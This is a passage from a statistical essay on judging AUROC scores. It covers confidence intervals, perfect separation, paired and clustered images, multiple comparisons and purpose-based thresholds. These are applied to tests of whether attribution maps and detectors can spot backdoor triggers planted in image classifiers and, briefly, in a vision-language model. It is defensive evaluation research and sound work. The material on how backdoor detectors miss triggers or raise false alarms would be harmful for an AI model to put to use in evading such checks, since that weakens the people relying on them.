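Once the scores exist, there is no need to assume a distribution. Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published the usual method in 1988. It works as follows:

1. For each abnormal image, compute the share of normal images that score lower than it does, with ties counting half. Call these shares $V_i$.
2. For each normal image, compute the share of abnormal images that score higher. Call these $W_j$.
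3. Compute the sample variances $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$.
4. The variance of the AUROC is $s_V^2/n_1 + s_W^2/n_0$.

The $V_i$ and the $W_j$ both average to the AUROC. In the earlier example, the normal images scored 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, and the abnormal ones scored 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4. The $V_i$ are 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the $W_j$ are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so both average 0.82. Their variances are 0.042 and 0.062. Each is divided by 5, the number of images in each group, so the variance of the AUROC is 0.0084 + 0.0124 = 0.0208 and the standard error is 0.144.

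The interval 0.82 ± 0.28 extends to 1.10, although an AUROC can't exceed 1. The standard remedy is to compute the interval on the scale of $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, called the logit, and to convert its ends back:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{SE}{A(1-A)}$$

For the ten images, this gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.97, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from worse than chance to nearly perfect. An interval about this wide can be expected with ten images.

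Computing the interval on the logit scale also makes it more reliable. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) simulated tests with a known AUROC and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 40 images in total and a true AUROC of 0.9, the plain symmetric interval contained the true value in only 89% of simulations. The logit interval stayed close to 95% across the settings with groups of equal size, and at worst it was slightly too wide.

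The bootstrap replaces formulas with computing time:

1. Draw 40 scores at random from the 40 abnormal scores, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the 40 normal scores.
3. Compute the AUROC of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

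*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Associations Between Routinely Collected Staging Information*, a study of rectal cancer, uses this procedure with 100,000 repetitions. It notes that the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for selection bias. An AUROC of 0.95 could therefore have a narrow interval even if it came from comparing harmonicas with everything else.

The bootstrap also has problems with very small groups. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) studies credit scores, where the rare group is borrowers who defaulted. With 25 or more defaulters, the intervals it compares hardly differ. With 20 or fewer, intervals based on the normal approximation contain the true AUROC more often than bootstrap intervals, but still less often than they should.

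### When the separation is perfect

If every abnormal image scores higher than every normal one, all the $V_i$ and $W_j$ equal 1. Their variances are then zero, and DeLong's interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because the two groups remain fully separated in every resample. The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives a standard error of zero, and the logit of 1 is infinite, so the interval can't be computed on the logit scale either. A zero-width interval is misleading here, because forty images can't prove that the method never fails.

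This problem arises in the audit, which reports an AUROC of 1.00 for guided backpropagation on all six backdoored networks. Symmetric intervals also become unreliable at AUROCs somewhat below 1.00. Hanley and McNeil calculate an equivalent number of independent pairs, $m = A(1-A)/SE^2$, and consider the symmetric interval unsuitable if fewer than five of those pairs would be misranked. With 40 images in each class, this happens above an AUROC of about 0.93, and all 24 of the audit's values for attribution maps on backdoors are in that range.

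Several intervals do exist at an observed 1.00, but they disagree considerably. For 40 and 40 images the lower limits of the two-sided 95% intervals are:

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| DeLong, bootstrap | 1.000 |
| Modified Wald interval with continuity correction | 0.994 |
| Wilson interval for a proportion, with $n = 80$ | 0.954 |
| Hanley–McNeil error evaluated at the limit | 0.950 |
| Disjoint pairs | 0.912 |

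Kottas and colleagues recommend the continuity-corrected Wald interval for small samples when only the AUROC and the number of images are available. But at an observed AUROC of 1.00, the interval's lower limit is only $1/(2n)$ below 1, where $n$ is the total number of images. Their simulations also stopped at a true AUROC of about 0.9, so the recommendation shouldn't be extended to perfect separation. The Wilson interval treats the AUROC as the proportion of successes in $n$ trials, and its lower limit at an observed 1.00 is $1/(1 + 1.96^2/n)$.

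The Hanley–McNeil entry uses an idea that *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) describes as an alternative to the usual interval. The tester computes the standard error at each candidate limit instead of at the observed AUROC. If the observed AUROC is 1.00, the lower limit is the value $L$ for which $1 - L$ equals 1.96 standard errors computed at $L$. If it is 0.70, the interval is 0.57 to 0.80, nearly the same as the logit interval.

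The last row has the simplest justification. Pair the 40 abnormal images with the 40 normal ones at random, so that each image occurs in exactly one pair. The pairs are then independent, and the abnormal image scores higher in each with a probability equal to the true AUROC, $\theta$. The probability that all 40 come out right is $\theta^{40}$ (ignoring ties). Setting this to 0.025 gives

$$\theta = 0.025^{1/40} = 0.912$$

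If the true value were below 0.912, all 40 pairs would be correct less than 2.5% of the time. If only a lower bound is needed, 0.05 can replace 0.025, which gives a bound of 0.928.

This method discards 1,560 of the 1,600 comparisons, which makes it much too cautious for smooth, bell-shaped scores. But suppose that the map fails completely on 5% of triggered images, which then score lower than every normal one. The true AUROC is 0.95, and a sample of 40 triggered images contains none of the failures with probability $0.95^{40} = 0.13$, in which case the intervals that start at 0.954 and 0.994 would miss the true value. Such failures are quite plausible, for example when the trigger falls on an object that the map highlights anyway. The disjoint-pair bound is therefore the safest choice, and it's also the easiest to explain.

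*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. Ten genes separated patients with sepsis from healthy people without error, and the paper uses this result as an example of when not to report a confidence interval for the AUROC. With 25 disjoint pairs, the one-sided lower bound on the AUROC is 0.887.

### Images that are not independent

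All the formulas so far assume that the images are separate draws. The design that uses each photograph with and without the trigger breaks this assumption, usually in the tester's favour. A cluttered photograph may score high in both versions. Its triggered version then scores higher than many normal images (a high $V_i$), while few triggered images score higher than its clean version (a low $W_i$), and the two effects partly cancel. With $n$ photographs, the variance becomes

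$$\frac{s_V^2 + s_W^2 + 2 s_{VW}}{n}$$

where $s_{VW}$ is the covariance of $V_i$ and $W_i$ over the photographs. In the earlier example of three photographs that score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 without the trigger and 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 with it, the $V_i$ are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the $W_i$ are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The formula for independent images gives a standard error of 0.27. The paired formula gives zero, because $V_i + W_i$ is the same for every photograph. Three photographs are of course too few to believe that zero, but the direction is typical: ignoring the pairing makes the interval too wide.

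The chance range of 0.37 to 0.63 is also too wide when each photograph is scored both with and without the trigger. If the trigger had no effect on the map, both versions of every photograph would have the same score and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A suitable test randomly swaps the labels "with trigger" and "without trigger" between the two versions of each photograph, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the chance range for that set of images.

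Several triggered copies of one photograph give less information than the same number of separate photographs. Suppose a tester takes ten photographs and puts the trigger in four positions on each, to make 40 abnormal images. If the scores of copies of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average score is $1 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.4$ times what 40 separate photographs would give. The 40 images therefore give about as much information as 12 separate photographs, and a confidence interval that treats them as 40 would be much too narrow.

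The remedy is to resample photographs instead of images. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* applies the same method to patients who contributed several observations each. It draws patients with replacement, keeps all the observations of every patient drawn, and repeats this 2,000 times. For trigger tests, each draw should take an original photograph with all its clean and triggered versions, which accounts for both the pairing and the multiple copies. With only ten photographs, though, the bootstrap is unreliable, and adding photographs helps far more than adding copies.

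### Comparing two methods on the same images

Suppose that Grad-CAM gets 0.70 and Integrated Gradients 0.80 on the same 40 and 40 images. The intervals are 0.585–0.815 and 0.70–0.90. They overlap, but overlap doesn't settle whether the methods differ, because both scores come from the same photographs. If the sampling errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

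$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_2}$$

If the correlation $r$ between the two AUROC estimates is 0, the standard error of their difference is 0.077, and a difference of 0.10 has a two-sided p-value of 0.19. The p-value falls to 0.07 with $r = 0.5$ and to 0.02 with $r = 0.7$. The same two AUROCs can therefore be compatible with chance or fairly good evidence of a difference, depending on $r$, which papers rarely report.

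The paired version of DeLong's test accounts for this without a separate estimate of $r$. For each abnormal image, the tester subtracts one method's $V_i$ from the other's, and does the same with the $W_j$ of each normal image. The variance of the difference in AUROC is the sample variance of the first set of differences divided by $n_1$, plus that of the second divided by $n_0$. The tester then divides the observed difference by its standard error and compares the result with 1.96. The R package pROC provides this test and a bootstrap alternative, and *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID* uses both. If the same photographs appear with and without the trigger, the bootstrap over photographs is better.

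Comparing two methods takes many more images when each is tested on a different set. According to Hanley and McNeil's tables, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80 requires 158 normal and 158 abnormal images per method, even with a one-sided test. For 0.70 and 0.75, it requires 652 of each. Hanley and McNeil warn that these figures do not apply when both methods are tested on the same images, where a paired analysis is much more powerful.

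### 154 values in one table

A table with many AUROCs will contain some striking ones by chance. If none of the scores in the audit could distinguish the two groups of images, about eight of the 154 AUROCs would still fall outside the 95% chance range. Since 66 do, most of those 66 reflect real differences between the groups, whatever their cause, but it is harder to tell which ones.

The audit's oddest value is the 0.28 for an early caricature layer on the blurred-faces network. It lies (0.50 − 0.28)/0.065 = 3.4 standard deviations below chance, which has a two-sided p-value of about 0.0007. That would be strong evidence if it were the only value examined, but the researchers noticed it because it was the lowest of 154. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of values examined, and 154 × 0.0007 is about 0.11. So even if every score were useless, a value this extreme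 somewhere in the table would not be very surprising.

That doesn't prove that the 0.28 is noise. The same caricatures gave 0.24 with SqueezeNet, and the p-value for that result is about 0.00006. Multiplied by 462, the number of values in the three versions of the table, it is still only 0.03. The SqueezeNet result isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the same images and caricatures. The 0.28 still probably isn't noise, but a fresh set of 40 harmonica photographs would be a much better test than any correction.

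Applying the Bonferroni correction to the whole table lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/154 ≈ 0.0003 and widens the chance range to 0.27–0.73. In the audit, 44 AUROC values lie above this range and none lie below it. More than half of the 44 come from attribution maps tested on backdoored inputs.

The correction is valid whether or not the values are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they are. The audit's values must be correlated, since different methods share photographs and networks. A permutation test can account for this, so that two methods with nearly identical scores count almost as one. For each network, the tester shuffles the labels "normal" and "abnormal" among the images, using the same shuffle for every method. The tester then recomputes the whole table and records the largest distance of any value from 0.5. After a few thousand rounds, the corrected limit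 is the distance that only 5% of the shuffled tables exceed.

Choosing one main comparison in advance is simpler than correcting for many. A tester who names one method, one layer and one kind of fault before seeing the results can use the ordinary 95% interval for that comparison and report all others as exploratory.

### New networks and new triggers

More images make the AUROC more precise for the network and the trigger under test. They don't show how the method would do on another network. The audit's caricatures from layer (4,0,3) illustrate the difference. On the six backdoored networks, their AUROCs are 0.64, 0.80, 0.67, 0.48, 0.77 and 0.72. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.115. At an AUROC of 0.68, the luck of the draw with 40 and 40 images explains a standard deviation of only 0.060. Subtracting variances leaves

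$$\sqrt{0.115^2 - 0.060^2} \approx 0.098$$

as a rough estimate of the real variation between networks.

Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between networks, $\sigma^2$ the variance due to the images and $M$ the number of networks, each tested on its own images. The mean AUROC then has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{M}$$

More images reduce $\sigma^2$ but do not change $\tau^2$. For the six networks, the standard error of the mean is $0.115/\sqrt6 = 0.047$. With so few networks, the multiplier should come from a t-distribution, which gives 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 0.68 ± 0.12. Unlimited images for each network would narrow it only to ±0.10, while twenty networks with 40 images of each class per network would narrow it to ±0.05.

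Guided backpropagation reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all six networks. If those six were a random sample, the method might still score below 1.00 on up to 39% of similar networks, by the same reasoning as for disjoint pairs ($0.05^{1/6} = 0.61$). Testing more images per network would not change that figure.

If computing the score involves training a classifier, the training adds further variation to the AUROC. Kolev and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training patients 1,000 times, repeated the gene selection and classifier training each time, and tested each classifier on the same 28 sick and 25 healthy people. The AUROCs averaged 0.51, but their standard deviation was 0.248, about three times the 0.080 that the null formula gives for a fixed score on a test set of this size. This is probably because about 83% of the genes differ between sick and healthy people, so a classifier trained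 on shuffled labels still tends to separate the groups, in one direction or the other. A classifier trained on attribution maps could behave in the same way if the two groups of images differ in content. A permutation test for such a detector therefore has to repeat the training after each shuffle of the labels.

#### Resampling at both levels

Radiology studies of new kinds of scan have long had this structure. In a multi-reader multi-case design, several radiologists read the same set of cases, and the result varies with both the readers and the cases. McNeil and Hanley (1984) review ways to account for variation between readers, within one reader, and between cases. In a test of attribution maps, the networks correspond to the readers and the photographs to the cases.

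With every photograph run through every network, a bootstrap at both levels goes like this:

1. Draw networks at random with replacement, as many as there are.
2. Draw photographs with replacement, keeping all versions of each, and use the same draw for every network.
3. Compute the AUROC of each drawn network on the drawn photographs, and average them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

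If each network has its own photographs, step 2 is done separately for each network. If several networks share a trigger, the tester draws triggers first and keeps all the networks trained with each one, since three networks with a smiley trigger give little evidence about results with a strawberry trigger. With only a handful of networks, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. For the six caricature values, resampling the networks alone gives about ±0.08, compared with ±0.12 from the t-distribution. With so few networks, the t-interval over their AUROCs is safer, as long as each network has its own images.

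The audit's score also depends on 12 reference models, which are a random sample of training seeds. Drawing these with replacement doesn't work well, because a model drawn twice has a distance of zero from its copy, and this lowers the denominator of the anomaly score. The jackknife avoids the problem by leaving out one model at a time. If $A_{(k)}$ is the AUROC without reference model $k$ and $\bar A$ is the average of the twelve results, the variance due to the reference models is approximately

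$$\frac{11}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\big(A_{(k)} - \bar A\big)^2$$

McNeil and Hanley use the same technique to find confidence limits for ROC curves that come from the same sample of patients.

What to resample depends on the claim. Resampling the photographs is enough for a claim about one network and one trigger. A claim about networks trained in the same way also requires resampling the networks, and a claim about triggers in general requires resampling over several triggers. Even then, the interval applies only to triggers similar to those tested, and an attacker could choose a different kind.

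## What AUROC is good enough

A confidence interval shows how precisely an AUROC was measured, but not whether it is high enough to be useful. Many researchers judge this by a fixed scale of grades, as in the 2022 audit, where values above 0.70 counted as acceptable.

### Where the grades come from

Denain and Steinhardt took their threshold from *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by David Hosmer, Stanley Lemeshow and Rodney Sturdivant. The 2013 edition grades an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.7 as poor, 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 as excellent, and 0.9 or more as outstanding. *Discrimination and calibration of models predicting risk* describes these labels as widely used, and *Frailty detection in older adults via fractal analysis of acceleration signals* calls them a rule of thumb.

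Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease. The grades describe how well these estimates separate people with the outcome from people without it. As *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates* points out, the AUROC can't go as high when an outcome has many causes, so 0.75 may be a good result in medicine. It is much less impressive for detecting a planted trigger, because the trigger is a single cause that the experimenter controls.

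The audit gives no reason why a scale for risk models should suit attribution maps, but its main contrast doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Of its 154 AUROCs, 50 are at least 0.7, 37 at least 0.8 and 27 at least 0.9. All 27 in the top grade are for backdoors.

### Objections to the grades

Other papers label the same AUROCs differently. An AUROC of 0.65 is poor in the textbook, "acceptable" in the lactation study and "satisfactory" in *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis*. An AUROC of 0.85 is excellent in the textbook, "outstanding" in the cardiomyopathy study and only "moderate accuracy" in *Logging-data-driven lithology identification of conglomerate reservoir*. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) quote more scales that contradict one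 another and conclude that the thresholds have no scientific basis. They also cite a 2022 article in which de Hond, Steyerberg and van Calster examined the labels in 58 papers and recommended reporting AUROCs without labels.

Round thresholds also give researchers a target. White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They excluded confidence limits and values with only one decimal place, sorted the remaining 212,000 or so into bins 0.01 wide, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. There were clearly more values than the curve predicted just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. The researchers infer that some authors reanalysed their data or picked among several results to get an AUROC above a threshold. Journals that prefer strong results could produce the same pattern, but it also appears in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers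 for impact. Some authors may still have chosen not to submit their weaker results.

The audit shows no such bunching, with nine AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.70 and six from 0.71 to 0.75. Denain and Steinhardt's main finding is that the methods often fail, so they had little reason to push values upwards, while someone presenting a new detector has more.

A conventional threshold still has advantages, though a threshold derived from the intended use would have most of them too if it were fixed in advance. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always pick one that the method passes. A common threshold also makes it possible to count successes across methods and papers. *Validation of CBCL depression scores of adolescents in three independent datasets* uses a conventional threshold properly. The study set a threshold of 0.8 beforehand and preregistered a one-sided bootstrap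 test against it. (The paper describes the p-value as the share of resampled AUROCs above 0.8, but a tester who wants to show that the true value exceeds 0.8 needs the share at or below 0.8 to be small.)

### From AUROC to detection rates

AUROC covers all cut-offs, while a user works with one. Converting between the two requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and abnormal scores follow a curve of the same width with mean $d$. The difference between a random abnormal and a random normal score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

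$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A cut-off of 1.645 flags 5% of normal images. An abnormal image exceeds it with probability

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi(d - 1.645) = \Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) - 1.645\big)$$

For an AUROC of 0.80, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.842, so $d$ is 1.19 and the true-positive rate is $\Phi(-0.455)$, or 32%. The last column of the table gives FPR95, the false-positive rate at the cut-off that catches 95% of abnormal images.

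| AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 6% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 5% |

At a 5% false positive rate, an "acceptable" detector with an AUROC of 0.70 misses more than 80% of abnormal images, and an "outstanding" one with an AUROC of 0.90 misses more than 40%.

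Real scores may not follow bell curves. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, found that the confidence scores of people reading bowel scans were far from normally distributed. Scores from attribution maps could also be irregular, such as when the maps mark a trigger clearly in some images and don't mark it at all in others.

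### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Take two hypothetical detectors. A patchy detector scores 60% of triggered images above every clean one and can't tell the remaining 40% from clean images. This could happen if the map misses the trigger whenever it lies on the main object. A clutter-prone detector scores 60% of clean images below every triggered one, but its scores for the remaining 40%, which are cluttered photographs, have the same distribution as its scores for triggered images. Both have an AUROC of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. Their ROC curves are

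$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{patchy}} = 0.6 + 0.4\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{clutter-prone}} = \min(1,\ 2.5\,\mathrm{FPR})$$

| False-positive rate | Caught by patchy detector | Caught by clutter-prone detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 29%. With a limit of 5% false positives, the patchy detector catches five times as many triggered images as the clutter-prone one. A user who must catch every triggered image, and can accept false alarms on 40% of clean images, needs the clutter-prone detector. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques* describes the same problem in medicine, where two models can have the same AUROC although one does better at high sensitivity and the other at high specificity.

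### When triggered images are rare

Most laboratory tests use about as many abnormal images as normal ones, but in practice triggered images may be very rare. If a share $\pi$ of images is triggered, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 5%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 under the bell-curve assumption. If 1 image in 1,000 is triggered, 100,000 images include 100 triggered ones. The detector catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so 1.8% of its alarms are correct. In a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean images, 95% of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common triggered images are.

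Raising the cut-off makes a larger share of alarms correct, but the detector misses more triggered images. With the same bell curves and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches only 43% of triggered images, and 30% of its alarms are correct.

Whether 1.8% is too low depends on the costs. Halligan and colleagues propose judging imaging tests by net benefit instead of AUROC. In its general form, net benefit is

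$$\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} - w\,(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where $w$ is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one catch. The detector in the example raises about 55 false alarms for each triggered image it catches, so it is worth using only if a catch is worth more than 55 false alarms. That could be true of a stop sign that a car would otherwise ignore, if a false alarm only makes the car slow down. It is unlikely to be true if every alarm requires an engineer.

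### Measures to report alongside AUROC

Four other measures can show what AUROC leaves out. The table gives their values for the two detectors that share an AUROC of 0.80.

| Measure | Patchy | Clutter-prone | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 0.62 | 0.125 | The user has a limit on false alarms |
| FPR95 | 0.875 | 0.38 | The user can accept few misses |
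| Partial AUROC up to 5% false positives | 0.61 | 0.06 | False alarms must be few, but the cut-off is still open |
| Precision-recall area, half of images triggered | 0.86 | 0.71 | Rarely, since few real streams look like this |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 triggered | 0.60 | 0.0025 | Someone inspects the highest scores first |

The true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate is the easiest measure to interpret, but estimating it requires many clean images. With only 40, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean images, its actual false-positive rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean images.

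FPR95, which is common in work on OOD inputs, depends heavily on the few abnormal images that are hardest to detect. With 40 abnormal images, catching 95% means catching 38, so the third-lowest abnormal score alone determines the cut-off.

Partial AUROC is the area under the left end of the ROC curve. The table shows this area divided by its width, which is the average true-positive rate over false-positive rates between 0% and 5%. Some software instead rescales the area so that chance performance scores 0.5. On that scale the patchy detector scores 0.80 and the clutter-prone one 0.52, so a paper has to state which version it uses.

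The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. The area under the curve depends on the share of test images that are abnormal, and a score no better than chance gets an area roughly equal to that share. An area measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how well the score will work on a stream where triggers are rare.

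### Is AUROC misleading when abnormal images are rare?

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is not a better measure than AUROC just because one class is much rarer than the other. They found 424 machine-learning papers claiming that it is. Of those, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only works that don't make it.

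Their argument starts from two formulas. Let $t$ be the score of a random abnormal image and $P(s>t)$ the share of all images that score above $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

where AUPRC is the precision-recall area. Both average the false-positive rate over the abnormal images, but AUPRC divides it by the share of images above the cut-off. Errors near the top of the ranking, where that share is small, therefore weigh more.

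A four-image example shows that AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking. The images, ranked from highest to lowest score, are clean, triggered, clean and triggered. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises AUROC from 0.25 to 0.50. The usual estimate of AUPRC, which averages the precision at each triggered image, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 after swapping the top two, but only to 0.58 after swapping the bottom two.

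McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the abnormal class is. They recommend AUROC for comparing methods with no particular use in mind and for uses where misses cause serious problems. They recommend AUPRC where false positives cause serious problems and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They warn that tuning by AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing among random changes by AUPRC improved the first group's AUROC and lowered the second's. On real data the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives. A defender who uses AUPRC to tune a detector on images from two sources could similarly favour the source that receives far more attacks.

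The strongest objection to AUROC is that a high value can hide many false alarms, like the 0.98 that came with 1.8% precision. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can make an AUROC less informative, but reply that comparing two models is a different task from judging one number. That is true, but AUROC can also mislead in comparisons. The patchy and clutter-prone detectors have the same AUROC, yet the patchy one is far better for a defender facing rare triggers. If nearly every realistic use of a detector requires few false alarms, treating all errors equally is not neutral. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures performance under that requirement more directly than the area under either curve.

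### Setting a threshold for a purpose

Thresholds set without a stated purpose still imply a view of the costs. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, make this objection to the cut-offs that doctors use to decide on treatment, which often rest on unstated assumptions about the cost of false positives and false negatives. A tester can make the assumptions explicit before scoring any test images:

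1. State the use: research evidence, triage or an alarm.
2. State how many false alarms the user can tolerate and how common abnormal images are likely to be.
3. Choose the measure that fits, and the lowest value that would still be useful.
4. Name the baseline that the method has to beat, such as an edge detector or a comparison of labels.
5. Require the lower confidence limit, not just the observed value, to clear the minimum, and require the same of the difference from the baseline.

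AUROC is a suitable measure for research evidence, and the minimum can be low. Suppose maps reach 0.65 with 200 images of each kind, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.70. If a clean network and the baselines both stay near 0.5 on the same images, this is good evidence that the maps respond to the fault, even though 0.65 is poor by the textbook standard.

In triage, a person inspects the images with the highest scores. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images are triggered and the person has time to inspect 500. Choosing those 500 at random would find an average of 0.5 triggered images. Under the bell-curve assumption, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 would find about three of the ten, and finding half of them takes an AUROC of about 0.88. With 100 triggered and 100 clean images, the observed AUROC would have to be about 0.93 for its lower limit to reach 0.88. Testing the detection rate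 directly is safer because it doesn't assume bell curves. The tester sets the cut-off so that it flags 5% of a separate set of clean images, then counts how many triggered images exceed it. If 60 of 100 do, the lower 95% limit on the detection rate is just above 50%.

An AUROC threshold is of little use for an alarm that runs unattended. A system that checks 100,000 images a day and may raise only ten false alarms needs a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about a third of triggered images at that rate, and catching 90% would require an AUROC of 0.9998. A test of ordinary size can't reliably distinguish these two values. The requirement should therefore limit the false-positive rate directly, and showing that this rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

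Published AUROCs are a risky basis for setting a minimum because small studies tend to overestimate performance. In the review *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, the four models with AUROCs above 0.90 came from studies of 82 to 539 patients, while two studies with 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported 0.68 and 0.71. Overfitting may explain the higher values, according to the review. A tester who wants to beat a published method should rerun it on the same images used to test the new method.

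Recent backdoor papers report AUROCs well above 0.70 for their own methods, such as 0.973 in *CLIP-Inspector*. The activation-based detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* has an AUROC of 0.987, with no misses and 2.6% false positives. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag about 27 prompts per 1,000, and about 3.7% of those alarms would be right. That would be excellent for triage, since the triggered prompt would be among the 27, but a filter that blocked every flagged prompt would reject about 26 harmless ones for each attack.

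## What tests on backdoor triggers have found

In the 2022 audit, scores from all four kinds of attribution map separated triggered images from clean ones with AUROCs of at least 0.94. Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues also planted triggers in image classifiers, but concluded that most attribution methods reveal them poorly. These findings are compatible because the audit tested whether the scores could detect triggered images, while the other two studies tested whether the maps highlighted the trigger itself. Yang and colleagues also tested highlighting.

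| Test | Networks | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Steinhardt | ResNet-50 | Distance of each image's map from clean networks' maps | AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Lin and colleagues | VGG-16, ResNet-50, AlexNet | Overlap of the highlighted box with the trigger, and the effect of replacing the box | Average overlap of 0.52 for the best method |
| Casper and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG-19 | Correlation between the map and the trigger's mask | Only occlusion consistently beats an edge detector |
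| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Share of the trigger among the top pixels, and the effect of replacing them | Most pixel-level methods beat Grad-CAM |

### How much of the trigger the maps cover

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, 12 for each of three architectures. Half of the networks have one backdoor, with a square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half have eight backdoors each, with triggers 20 pixels wide that differ in texture, colour or shape. The trigger is always in the bottom right corner for some networks and at a random position for others.

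The researchers selected 100 photographs, stamped the trigger on them, and computed attribution maps for the images that the network then misclassified. They tried seven methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME. Feature ablation divides the image into blocks and measures how the output changes when it alters one block. LIME runs the network on many partly covered copies of the image, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses that model's weights as attributions.

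The table averages their published results over all 36 networks. Intersection over union measures how much the trigger overlaps with a box around the edges in the map. The recovering rate is the share of images that return to the correct label when the original pixels replace everything in that box.

| Method | Intersection over union | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.70 |
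| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.64 |

An intersection over union of 0.52 is a modest overlap. A box the same size as the trigger would score 0.52 if it covered about two thirds of the trigger.

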